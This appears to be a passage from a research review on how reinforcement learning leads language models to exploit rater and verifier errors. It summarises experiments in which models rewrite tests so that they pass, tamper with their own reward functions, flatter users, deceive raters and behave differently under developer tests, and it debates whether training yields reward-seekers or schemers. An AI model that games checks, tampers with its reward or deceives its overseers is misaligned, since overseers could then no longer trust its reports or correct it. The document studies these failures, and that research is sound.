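Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 65% of answers to easy ones. For a pattern with a false positive rate of 60%, the formula gives +1.0 on hard problems and −0.1 on easy ones. Training therefore makes the pattern more common on hard problems and slowly less common on easy ones.

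Part of this difference comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Lambert notes that this division gives extra weight to questions that nearly all answers get right or nearly all get wrong. Lyu and colleagues calculate that without it, an accepted answer would still have an advantage of about 0.8 on hard problems and 0.35 on easy ones. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole result.

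### From common tricks to more convincing ones

How often a policy exploits each flaw at the start of training predicts only which flaw comes to dominate first. In four of the six two-pattern runs, a common trick initially beat a rarer one that the judge accepted more often. In three of those four, the rarer trick later took over. Once the first trick filled most groups, the average acceptance rate approached that trick's own rate of 60% to 70%, so only responses accepted more often than that could become more common. In the fourth run, the policy had stopped producing the rarer trick, so the first one remained dominant. Training can move a policy from a crude deception to a more effective one without any planning, as long as the policy still occasionally produces the more effective one.

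Blocking one exploitable pattern may only lead training to another. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues repeated the training with a rule that rejected the pattern exploited the first time. A different pattern was exploited instead, starting just 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

The number of questions an error covers also matters. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that training amplifies a wrong answer that an automatic checker accepts on many questions and suppresses one that it accepts on only a few. The policy tends to carry the answer over to other questions, and wherever the checker rejects it, the update lowers its probability. This supports Yudkowsky's emphasis on errors that a short rule can describe. If raters believe confident answers on every subject, sounding confident earns reward on almost every question, but repeating their false belief about one historical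 date does not.

The reward alone does not show whether a model is learning to exploit errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that the total share of accepted answers can rise while exploits make up a growing part of those answers.

### Where the flaws come from

The experiment by Lyu and colleagues shows which flaw prevails once a policy has several, but not that a policy will develop them without seeding. Before seeding, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 answers fell into any of the 14 patterns. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would have given fewer than 0.03 rewards per step, about 70 times less than for any pattern that a policy exploited first. The three unseeded control runs showed no exploitation. Exploitation was more common after larger seeding doses, but the trend narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

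Other experiments give stronger evidence that propensity matters. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle written as a program, along with the file that tested it. A model could solve the puzzle, or it could cheat by changing the target number or rewriting the test so that it always passed. After reinforcement learning, two of eight unprepared models had learned to cheat, and the other six had got better at the puzzle.

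They then fine-tuned the six honest models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping only those that passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. After further reinforcement learning, one 7-billion-parameter model cheated in over 96% of its final answers. Some smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated. The share of cheating examples mattered even when the total stayed at 2,000. In one 3-billion-parameter model, cheating levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the examples contained cheating, and at roughly 50% when 10% or 20% did.

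These results make the seeding by Lyu and colleagues look less artificial, because a policy can pick up a flaw by imitating another model, and the two unprepared models that cheated had needed no demonstrations. The small size of Lyu and colleagues' policy may not be a decisive limitation either. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a weak AI judge to score medical answers against a list of criteria. A stronger panel of judges at first rejected near 39% of the criteria that the weak judge newly credited, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points during training. The rise was about the same in policies of up to 32 billion parameters.

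### What this implies for human raters

The particular errors in these experiments do not carry over to human raters, since no person would accept "{" as the answer to a maths problem. But the mechanism may well, because the update is computed the same way from human and automatic verdicts. Shapira and colleagues reach a similar result for rewards learned from human comparisons. In their analysis, the change in how often a policy agrees with a user's false belief is proportional to p · (1 − p), where p is how often it agreed before training. The change is therefore small for a policy that almost never agreed, even if raters would strongly prefer agreement.

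Training probably exploits common human blind spots early, because language models already give answers that are confident but wrong, long-winded, or too quick to agree with the user. Suppose a policy gives confident wrong answers to 20% of hard questions and raters accept half of them. With 256 answers per step, training would reward about 26 of these errors per step. Now suppose a well-styled invented citation would fool 95% of raters, but the policy produces one only once in 100,000 answers. Training would reward it about once every 400 steps. The policy would therefore learn to sound confident long before it learned to invent citations, even though invented citations would fool more raters. However, confident wrong answers would become more common only if raters accepted fewer than half of the policy's other answers.

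Hard questions are a particular concern with human raters. Few honest answers to them succeed, so training strongly reinforces a wrong answer that wins approval. Hard questions are often also the hardest for raters to check, so raters approve a larger share of wrong answers.

The KL penalty, which Lyu and colleagues did not use, also limits rare exploits. Under the penalty in the earlier example, a half-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 150. An answer that starts with a probability of 10% therefore reaches about 94%, but one that starts at 1 in 100,000 reaches only about 0.15%.

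In this account, knowledge of raters would matter because it would make a policy try exploits more often. If a policy that understood which citations people trust tried the forgery in 1% of its answers, training would reward the forgery about 2.4 times per step instead of once in 400 steps, even though the raters would be no easier to fool. The tendency to forge might come from persuasive writing in the model's pretraining data or from explicit reasoning about who grades its answers.

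Knowledge of its raters could also change where a policy uses a trick. Suppose raters fall for some falsehood on 10% of questions, and a policy tells it in 2% of its answers. The falsehood fools raters in 0.2% of answers if the policy spreads it evenly across questions, but in 2% if the policy tells it only where raters will believe it. Trial and error can produce the same targeting, but only after the policy has tried the falsehood on enough different questions for training to distinguish where it works from where it fails.

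## Whether training produces policies that seek reward

Feedback training strengthens whatever led a policy to an approved answer. That could be knowledge of the subject, a habit of sounding confident or a calculation about what the raters will accept. Cotra expects the calculation to prevail in capable models. In the main reply, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that a policy aiming at reward is only one of many that training might produce.

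### Reward as reinforcement

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it earns a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. The essay's main example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends". None of these thoughts is about reward, so the person grows fonder of pizza and company. If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would have strengthened that thought, and the person could in time have come to care about reward itself.

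The example does not entirely support Turner, who concedes in a footnote that most people, unless very hungry, would choose the pleasure without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. Turner claims that reward will not be an agent's main aim, but allows that it may be a secondary one.

In a second example, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Suppose the robot later learns that pressing the button changes its behaviour. Training has strengthened its tendency to find and bin rubbish, so it has no obvious reason to seize the button. If it cares about tidying, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead.

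Textbook theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms learn the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume that the learner tries every action. Such a learner would eventually cross the world to take cocaine if the drug were rewarding enough. Real learners never try most actions. As with the flawed patterns in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, training cannot reinforce tampering with the reward if the policy never tampers.

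A policy that explores too little can also miss better behaviour. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes agents trained in small text-based worlds whose visible reward left out a safety goal. The agents settled on strategies that earned the visible reward before they had come across the safe one. This happened in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and prompting them to explore did not fix it.

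### Whether selection for reward is enough

Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that aim at it, just as evolution selected for passing on genes without making that people's aim. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things.

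Christiano disagreed in a comment on Turner's essay. A model that understands the world well and picks the actions it expects to earn reward will tend to outscore one that tries to complete the task, so Christiano expects gradient descent to favour it over time. Limited exploration could plausibly produce a model that cares about the task instead, but only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which Christiano called "an extremely strong condition". Human feedback does not meet this condition, because raters have blind spots. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that a model trained on human feedback may almost always be able to do slightly better by working out what will get the highest score from the rater.

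Steve Byrnes, defending a softer version of Turner's claim, replied that the order of events matters. In the first examples a model is trained on, reward and task completion may go together, and the model may come to care about either or both. If it cares mainly about the task by the time it understands its own training, it may avoid experiences that would change what it cares about.

The comparison with evolution shows that selecting for something need not produce agents that aim at it, but does not show how often such agents will result. Christiano's argument is harder to dismiss for feedback training, where reward and correctness regularly differ. But it leaves out policies that do not seek reward and have merely learned their raters' errors one by one. These can also outscore a policy that tries to do the task.

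### Cotra's three counter-arguments

Cotra's *Appendices* consider three reasons why training might favour honesty even when playing the training game would score higher.

Honesty may come more naturally to a network than deception, because it might be simpler to report what it has inferred than to maintain a second story, just as people find it tiring to keep up a lie. Cotra answers that people do lie when the stakes are high enough, as undercover agents do to stay alive. The strain people feel when lying may also be a product of human evolution that training need not reproduce in a model. Cotra thinks simplicity could lead training to favor honesty only if honesty reduced the model's reward very little.

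A model might also learn honesty early and keep it. If raters punished its first clumsy tricks, it might come to dislike trickery for good, much as children who learn not to steal usually grow into adults who don't steal even when they could get away with it. Cotra thinks early training could just as easily instil some other motive that went with success, such as curiosity, and doubts that a dislike of tricks would survive steady, substantial rewards for deception. Unlike a child, a language model has already read papers about reinforcement learning when its own begins, and it may start aiming at reward almost immediately.

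Turner's point about untried behaviour weakens part of this answer, because deception can earn steady rewards only if the model keeps attempting it. If an early aversion leaves a model deceiving its raters once in a million answers, a run like those of Lyu and colleagues, with 300 steps of 256 answers, would contain about 0.08 deceptions on average, so training would probably never reward one. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) suggests that many current models don't learn some kinds of cheating that would have earned reward, because they never tried them during training. However, a run of a hundred million answers would contain about a hundred deceptions, so an aversion of fixed strength gives less protection in longer runs.

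The third reason is that gradient descent often works better than theory predicts. Very large networks should overfit their training data, for example, but they often generalise well. Cotra replies that "better" here means producing models that score highly, or that do in new situations what would have scored highly there. This does not address the worry that high-scoring behaviour differs from what people want.

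*Appendices* also describe an experiment that would change Cotra's mind:

1. Show that a pretrained model has some ability, such as recognising the colour red.
2. Choose a reward that should encourage the model to use it, such as a point for every red object it approaches.
3. Predict that the model will do some other specific thing instead, such as approach purple objects.
4. Train the model and show that the prediction was right.

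Cotra would want many such results in different domains. She thinks anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the training game is claiming to know a particular way that gradient descent consistently falls short of the best score, and should be able to predict such shortfalls.

Lyu and colleagues partly did this. They correctly predicted which trick a policy would exploit first, which was sometimes the one that the judge accepted less often. But the policy often switched to the more effective trick later, as Cotra would expect.

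The two sides also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Cotra's default expectation is that training produces the highest-scoring policy, and she asks for evidence of a specific departure from it. Turner treats reward-seeking as one hypothesis among many, so he wants a detailed account of how training would produce it.

### How a policy could learn to track reward

One such account starts from a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A network with no memory learns to pull the left lever if that is the rewarded one. If the experimenter then swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling left until further training slowly undoes the habit. If the network instead receives its recent rewards as input, and the experimenter swaps the levers often during training, it can learn to switch after a few failures. It will keep doing so even after training stops updating its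 weights. The same policy-gradient method trains both networks, but only the second learns a policy that follows the reward.

The second network had to receive its rewards as input, and the action that earned them had to change often. A chatbot does not usually receive its scores as input, though it may infer from a prompt who will judge the answer. The example also cannot show that the network would sacrifice a task for reward, because its whole task is to pull the lever that gives reward.

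*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study when reasoning about reward would displace task-specific habits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a policy reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts and succeeds in 80% of those, while its habits succeed in 60% of the rest. Reasoning about reward will become more common, but slowly, because it is rare. Meanwhile, the habits get 99% of the practice. If their success rate reaches 80% before reasoning about reward becomes common, that reasoning no longer has an advantage and stops spreading.

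Training on many kinds of task changes the outcome if reasoning about reward carries over between tasks at least as well as the habits do. In the model, the rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to win, roughly following a power law. This supports Cotra's emphasis on diverse tasks. But the model assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average, and nobody has yet tested its predictions on language models. One reader commented that arithmetic is also useful across many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

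### Cheating on the task and wanting the reward

By 2025, language models were often cheating on their tasks, and people asked Turner whether this refuted the 2022 essay. Turner replied in a second essay that the term "reward hacking" covers two different things. Specification gaming means finding an unintended kind of output that scores well, such as a program that contains the expected answers to its tests instead of computing them. Reward optimisation means trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the reward function so that it always returns the maximum. Turner considers nearly all the observed cheating to be specification gaming, which the first essay did not rule out.

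Specification gaming is common, and reinforcement learning can increase it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open models and found that training them to reason raised their rates of specification gaming by 32% to 170%. This fits Turner's account, in which training reinforces whatever solution happened to score well, but the rates could also have risen because the models had begun to aim at reward.

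Turner's main evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an experiment by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to cheat on, then gave them a chance to rewrite their own reward function, which training had never taught them to do. By Turner's count, a model did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials (0.02%), whereas a reward optimiser should have done so nearly every time.

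Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, draw a more worrying conclusion from the same experiment. They agree that tampering was rare and the training artificial, but they point out that the models generalised from ordinary cheating to altering their own reward. Retraining the models not to cheat did not eliminate this behaviour, and neither did training them to be harmless.

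The low rate of tampering is good evidence that these models were not reward optimisers. It is weaker evidence about what further training would do, because the experiment tested whether tampering would appear, not whether it would increase once it was rewarded. At 256 answers per step, a policy that tampered once in 4,000 answers would do so about once every 16 steps. If tampering needed a few hundred rewards to become established, as the patterns in Lyu and colleagues' experiment did, it would take several thousand steps, provided nobody noticed and the policy's other answers usually scored lower.

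Simple agents do learn to tamper with their reward when tampering is easy from the start. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studied small agents that could refill their own reward signal. They refilled it and left the task unsolved, even though solving it would have earned more reward. When refilling carried a modest penalty, they returned to the task. Turner anticipated this case in the first essay and recommended keeping the reward button out of an agent's reach until the agent can foresee the effects of pressing it.

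### What Turner changed and predicted

Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. In the first essay, he assumed that an agent starts reinforcement learning with no concept of reward and acquires other aims before it learns of one. He has withdrawn that argument because language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so training could find and strengthen thoughts about it. Cotra had made much the same point against the idea that a model learns honesty early.

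Turner also worries that models, having read many stories in which clever AI systems pursue reward, may do the same once they see themselves as clever AI systems. It also now looks easy to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimiser, and has published conditions that would prove this wrong. A credible published result would have to describe a system that:

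- chooses reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time, in varied settings;
- acquired this tendency through standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations telling it to maximise reward; and
- tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with it or deceiving whoever assigns it.

A second prediction additionally requires evidence that the tendency came from reinforcement learning and not from imitating stories about AI. One way to get this evidence would be to reproduce the result in a model that had never been trained on text about AI.

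The third condition blurs the boundary between the two kinds of cheating when the raters are human. A chatbot that deliberately tells raters a falsehood they will accept is deceiving the people who assign its reward, so it could meet that condition without altering a computer's memory. It would still have to pass the first test, which is hard to set up because doing what the rater asked and pleasing the rater usually require the same behavior.

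A model's written reasoning does not settle the question either. If it writes that an action will bring "higher reward", it may be using the word loosely for doing well, repeating a phrase from its pretraining data, pursuing reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for itself. Changing what a model believes about its grader gives better evidence. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and found that the model sided with the grader more as training went on. This result counts against confidently dismissing reward-seeking, but it does not meet Turner's conditions.

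### What the reply leaves open

Turner's argument is about why a policy exploits its raters and what it will do in new settings. Even if the argument is right, ordinary reinforcement can still produce the exploitation. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of policy that could all score as highly as possible in training. The first seeks reward or something closely tied to it. The second, a "schemer", has some long-term goal and earns reward to keep its influence. The third, a "kludge", is a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce high-scoring behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) gives flattering the user as an example of what a kludge might include.

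Suppose that raters believe confident wrong answers about medicine. A policy with a habit of sounding confident and one that seeks reward would give the same answers in training, but they could differ afterwards:

| Situation | Habit of sounding confident | Policy that seeks reward |
|---|---|---|
| The same raters judge a new medical question | Confident, sometimes wrong | Confident, sometimes wrong |
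| The policy learns that doctors will check every answer | Confident, sometimes wrong | As accurate as it can manage |
| Nobody will score the answer | Confident, sometimes wrong | Uncertain |
| The policy can change its own recorded score | Probably ignores the chance | Changes the score |

A policy that seeks reward and one that acts from habit may give a patient the same bad advice. The habit is harder to correct by announcing better raters, because it persists until training removes it. The reward-seeking policy is more dangerous where it could gain by deceiving its developers or taking control of the scoring.

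Turner's reply therefore doesn't refute Cotra's more modest conclusion, about manipulating raters, if manipulation includes habits formed by trial and error. It is a much stronger objection to her larger conclusion, about AI systems seizing control.

### Selection by developers

Developers also select for reward, whatever the learning algorithm does. They compare algorithms, settings and training runs, and tend to keep the ones that score highest. If a policy misses reward because it never tries some action, they are likely to treat that as a fault and look for a method that explores more. As methods improve, policies may therefore try some of the actions that Turner's argument assumes go untried.

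Turner accepts that developers exert this pressure but doubts it is strong enough to produce policies that care about reward. Picking the best of 1,000 training runs conveys only about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000), far too little to specify a complicated motive. But a single choice can have large effects if it changes how every later update works, as the choice of exploration method does.

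Developers also reject models that visibly misbehave, which works against reward-seekers. Mallen and Shlegeris describe "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that cares only about its current reward accepts, even if it knows the developers will then retrain it. One that wants to remain in use, or has a longer-term goal, has a reason to decline. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) warns that training against signs of reward-seeking could replace obvious reward-seekers with models whose motives are harder to detect, or teach a reward-seeker to distrust the offer. *Fitness-Seekers* also calls it "far from certain" that training will produce any of these motives.

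A model that had only learned to repeat its raters' misconceptions could also pass an honest test, because it does not seek the reward offered.

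## What pretraining teaches a model about persuading people

A model can exploit its raters only if it sometimes makes convincing mistakes, and it may already make them from pretraining alone. A model that knows how to persuade people may never use that knowledge, may use it when asked, or may use it unasked because training rewarded it. Only the last of these counts as exploiting raters, but most of the evidence is about whether models know how to persuade people and whether they do so when asked.

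### Knowledge before any feedback

A model has to estimate whether a customer will agree in order to predict the next line of a sales call, and knowing which claims people accept without checking helps it predict the replies to a forum post. Pretraining text also includes textbooks on rhetoric and cognitive biases, published instructions for raters, and research on feedback training itself. In 2023, Hosking and colleagues reported that crowdworkers miss errors in assertive answers, and a model pretrained since then may well have been trained on that finding. For reasons like these, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, considers it plausible that such models are powerful persuaders or could become so with training.

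Researchers can measure some of this knowledge in base models, which have been through pretraining but not feedback training. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 base models and their tuned versions predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in games. In one game, a seller who profits from every sale describes a product of high or low quality, and a person who knows something of the seller's record decides whether to buy. The base model predicted the buyers' decisions better than its tuned version in 32 of 36 valid comparisons. Across all four kinds of multi-round game, the base model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons.

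The tuned versions did better on one-off games and lotteries, where people behave more as textbooks recommend. The researchers conclude that tuning shifts a model towards predicting what people endorse and away from what they actually do. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports a similar pattern: each new generation of base models matches human behaviour better, but post-training pulls newer models further from it. Models therefore seem to learn how people respond to a self-interested speaker during pretraining, and tuning may even weaken that knowledge.

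Tuned models still know a good deal about how people respond. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 predicted the results of survey experiments on Americans. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects, and about as strongly for unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data. It did poorly on field experiments and on differences between demographic groups. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) warns against inferring that a model can predict experimental effects just because its simulated answers look like human ones.

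A model can also pick up human errors without learning that they are errors. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that models' human-like cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining and much less from instruction tuning. A model with these biases will repeat human mistakes in its answers, and raters who make the same mistakes will tend to accept them.

### Persuading people on request

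Studies of persuasion usually test models that have already had feedback training, so they cannot isolate what pretraining contributed. But the experiments below used general-purpose models not trained specifically to persuade.

Early results showed that language models were about as persuasive as people on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a standardised difference of only 0.02, though results varied widely. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message from GPT-4 or an older model.

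Conversations with newer models have given different results. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people earned money for correct quiz answers while a persuader tried to steer them towards the right or the wrong one of two options. When the persuader argued for the wrong option, people chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35.4% of the time with human persuaders, who were paid for success. Claude's influence faded over repeated questions, while the humans' did not. Raters who judge many answers from one model might also grow wary, but only if they found out which answers had been wrong.

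*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of human and AI persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers told the AI to persuade by providing information.

| Human persuaders | Shift achieved by the humans (points) | AI's additional shift (points) |
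|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from false ones. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

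Raters who respond this way would reward answers that contain more claims, true or not. Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, but the fading would not protect feedback training, because raters judge answers right away.

These results may depend on conversation, whereas a rater often judges a single written answer. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 wrote texts on ten divisive issues, tailored to each reader, but they changed readers' attitudes no more than neutral texts did. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that four newer models all persuaded people more than a human advocate did on immigration, but it compared a conversation with a model to a video of the advocate lasting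 under a minute. Political opinions may also be harder to change than a rater's verdict on an unfamiliar fact, so the null result for written texts is only weakly reassuring.

Persuading people does not require working out what a particular person thinks. Moore, Cooper and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's o3 in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026). The persuader had to get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals by revealing some facts and withholding others. The first target was a program that changed its choice only when the facts available to it justified the change. When o3 could see the program's information and preferences, it succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 22% for human persuaders. When it had to find these out by asking, it succeeded only 6% of the time, compared with 29% for humans.

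With human targets playing assigned roles, o3 succeeded in 51% of games even when it had to find out what they wanted. Human persuaders succeeded in 34%, but the difference was not statistically significant. o3 asked almost no questions and supplied a lot of information, so its skill looks more like a set of methods that work on most people than an ability to read one person. Such methods are enough to exploit blind spots, which raters share by definition.

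### Knowing without using

Most base models rarely act on the simple fact that people like agreement. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five base models and their tuned versions multiple-choice questions with misleading cues. In one type of cue, the user mentions believing that a wrong option is correct. The researchers counted how often a model that answered correctly without this cue chose the wrong option with it.

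| Model family | Switches by the base model | Switches by the tuned model (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 5,950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | 5,220 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 5,630 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | 7,150 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,580 | 3,680 |

In four families, the base model switched less than 4% as often as the tuned one. Qwen is a clear exception, possibly because its developers used tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it.

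These figures do not prove that raters' approval taught the tuned models to give in. Tuning also includes imitating demonstrations, and some of the cues, such as wrongly answered example questions, have little to do with pleasing anyone. A base model that answers fewer questions correctly also has fewer correct answers to switch away from. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss, and it shows that a model can have read many examples of flattery without flattering its user.

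### Davis and Wentworth on staying close to human text

In the comments on Zack Davis's dialogue, Davis and John Wentworth debated whether pretraining protects against exploitation or prepares a model for it. Davis wrote as the optimist Simplicia and Wentworth as the pessimist Doomimir, though Wentworth warned that he would not endorse everything Doomimir said.

Wentworth argued that models can learn raters' predictable errors bit by bit, long before they fully understand the rater. As an example, he cited a robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. He had also heard from people who work on RLHF that larger models exploit raters' mistakes more.

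Davis replied that the robot had learned everything by trial and error, whereas a language model gets most of its abilities from predicting human text. Feedback training then adjusts the model only slightly, and the KL penalty keeps it near its starting point. GPT-4 can explain bribery because people have written about it, and this ability does not mean that the model is trying to obtain reward. Davis expected some sycophancy, but thought that a model would have to move far from its starting point before it spontaneously threatened or bribed its raters.

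Wentworth answered that nobody had shown why staying close to internet text should make exploitation less likely. He argued that the text is full of people tricking one another, so pretraining should make the tricks easier to learn. Another reply in the thread added that the KL penalty is large only for outputs the starting model would almost never produce, so it should do little to discourage threats and promises, which are common on the web.

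This matches the earlier calculation, in which the same reward advantage made a common answer dominant but left a very rare one rare. The penalty therefore protects much better against tricks that are rare in human text than against common ones.

Davis then asked why GPT-4 didn't threaten or bribe its raters, since it was clever enough to think of it. Like Turner, he answered that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward and does not make a model search for the best way to earn more. If so, rewarding honesty where mistakes are harmless might produce a model that stays honest elsewhere. Developers could also study each generation of models and correct its faults before building the next.

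Wentworth thought threats and bribes were absent because they don't work. He recalled a Boy Scout exercise in which each person had to talk a partner into opening a closed fist. Only two succeeded. One paid a dollar, and Wentworth tricked his partner into thinking the exercise had ended. He expected models to exploit raters in ways that are similarly hard to notice, such as repeating popular falsehoods, adding detailed citations that nobody checks, or recommending options whose drawbacks appear only years later.

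Davis's and Wentworth's views both explain the absence of bribes, so that absence does not favour either. Davis's view predicts mild faults, such as flattery, that developers can detect and reduce. He cited Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger policy exploited its reward model no more than a smaller one. Wentworth's view predicts that exploitation grows as models become more capable and is concentrated where raters cannot check. To observe this exploitation, researchers would need a standard of correctness better than the raters' own.

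Wentworth pointed to an OpenAI experiment in which a strong pretrained model learned from a weaker model's labels. By his rough estimate for language tasks, the weak model was wrong 40% of the time, and the strong model repeated about 70% of those errors. The strong model was therefore wrong on about 28% of questions because it copied the weak model, and on another 6% for other reasons. Another commenter objected that strong models trained with more computing power copied fewer of the errors. Most of the strong model's mistakes came from the weak model, but its own knowledge helped it reject some of the weak model's errors. The strong model also learned by imitating labels rather than by earning reward.

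### A model that read about its graders

Anthropic's auditing-game model is a more direct test of whether reading about a grader's weaknesses leads a model to exploit them. In 2025, Marks and colleagues built a model with a hidden aim and challenged four teams to investigate it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe how it was built and repeat the process with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B.

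Both groups first trained their model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate and penalise advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit most of the biases but held out five, which appeared only in the documents.

In the replication, the model answered each prompt several times, sometimes with instructions to maximise its reward and an opening line that began a plan to exploit the biases. A second model counted the biases each answer exploited. Direct preference optimisation, with the instructions removed, then trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest-scoring ones. Afterwards the model exploited both groups of biases more often, including the five it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

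The result depended on the training method. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model only to imitate the high-scoring answers, it exploited the trained biases more than it had after reading the documents, but exploited the held-out biases less. They suspect that their filter missed some examples in which the model didn't exploit a held-out bias, and that these examples taught it to ignore those biases.

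Another test used biases that the model first encountered in a prompt. The prompt contained several news articles, one of which mentioned that a reward model liked a certain feature, such as bullet points. The model then answered a question about a different article. Control versions attributed the preference to someone else, such as a mathematician. During training, the original model's tendency to follow a reward model's preference more than anyone else's grew by 11 percentage points. The Llama version's increase was small and within the margin of error.

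These results add to the account in which training reinforces only what a policy has already tried. A policy rewarded for exploiting some weaknesses may begin to exploit others it has only read about, so training doesn't have to discover each one by chance. This supports Wentworth's claim that knowledge from text can make exploitation easier.

But the researchers built the model to behave this way, so it shows that the behaviour is possible, not how often it arises. The documents stated each bias plainly and repeatedly, the researchers generated many of the training answers by asking for ones that exploited the biases, and they rewarded only exploitation. In ordinary training, facts about raters are scattered among billions of other sentences, nobody asks the model to exploit raters, and much of the reward is for good answers. The biases also belonged to reward models and would not have fooled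 a person, who would notice chocolate in a recipe for onion soup.

### Documents about reward hacking

Training a model on documents about a behaviour can change how it acts, even before any training with rewards. In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues continued the pretraining of several Anthropic models on one of two sets of synthetic documents (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). One set described Claude as always exploiting flaws in its reward when it can, and the other described it as never doing so. Both sets discussed this behaviour without demonstrating it. The researchers then gave the models tasks with an incentive to cheat, for example by writing a misleadingly favourable review of a phone.

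| Model | Measure | Before the documents | After "always" documents | After "never" documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | Cheated | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Largest | Reasoned about maximising reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku | Cheated | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku | Reasoned about maximising reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Text about AI can thus push a model towards exploitation or away from it. The "never" documents reduced cheating even though they discussed reward just as openly, so text about a model's own conduct matters as well as text about its graders. Turner concedes that language models have already learned about reward by the time reinforcement learning begins, but this does not determine how they will use what they have learned.

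More realistic training afterwards removed most of the harm. Attempts to overwrite a program's tests were already rare and fell to zero or near zero, while smaller effects on cheating and political flattery sometimes remained. Hu and colleagues also used far more text on the subject than a model would normally be trained on, and placed it all at the end of pretraining, so ordinary documents probably have much weaker effects.

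In a further experiment, the researchers first trained models on examples of helpful answers, and afterward none of them often reasoned about reward. They then applied reinforcement learning with a grader that accepted both honest solutions and cheating. All the models cheated more, but those that had read the "always" documents reasoned about reward much more often than the rest. Tests run just before reinforcement learning would have shown little of this difference.

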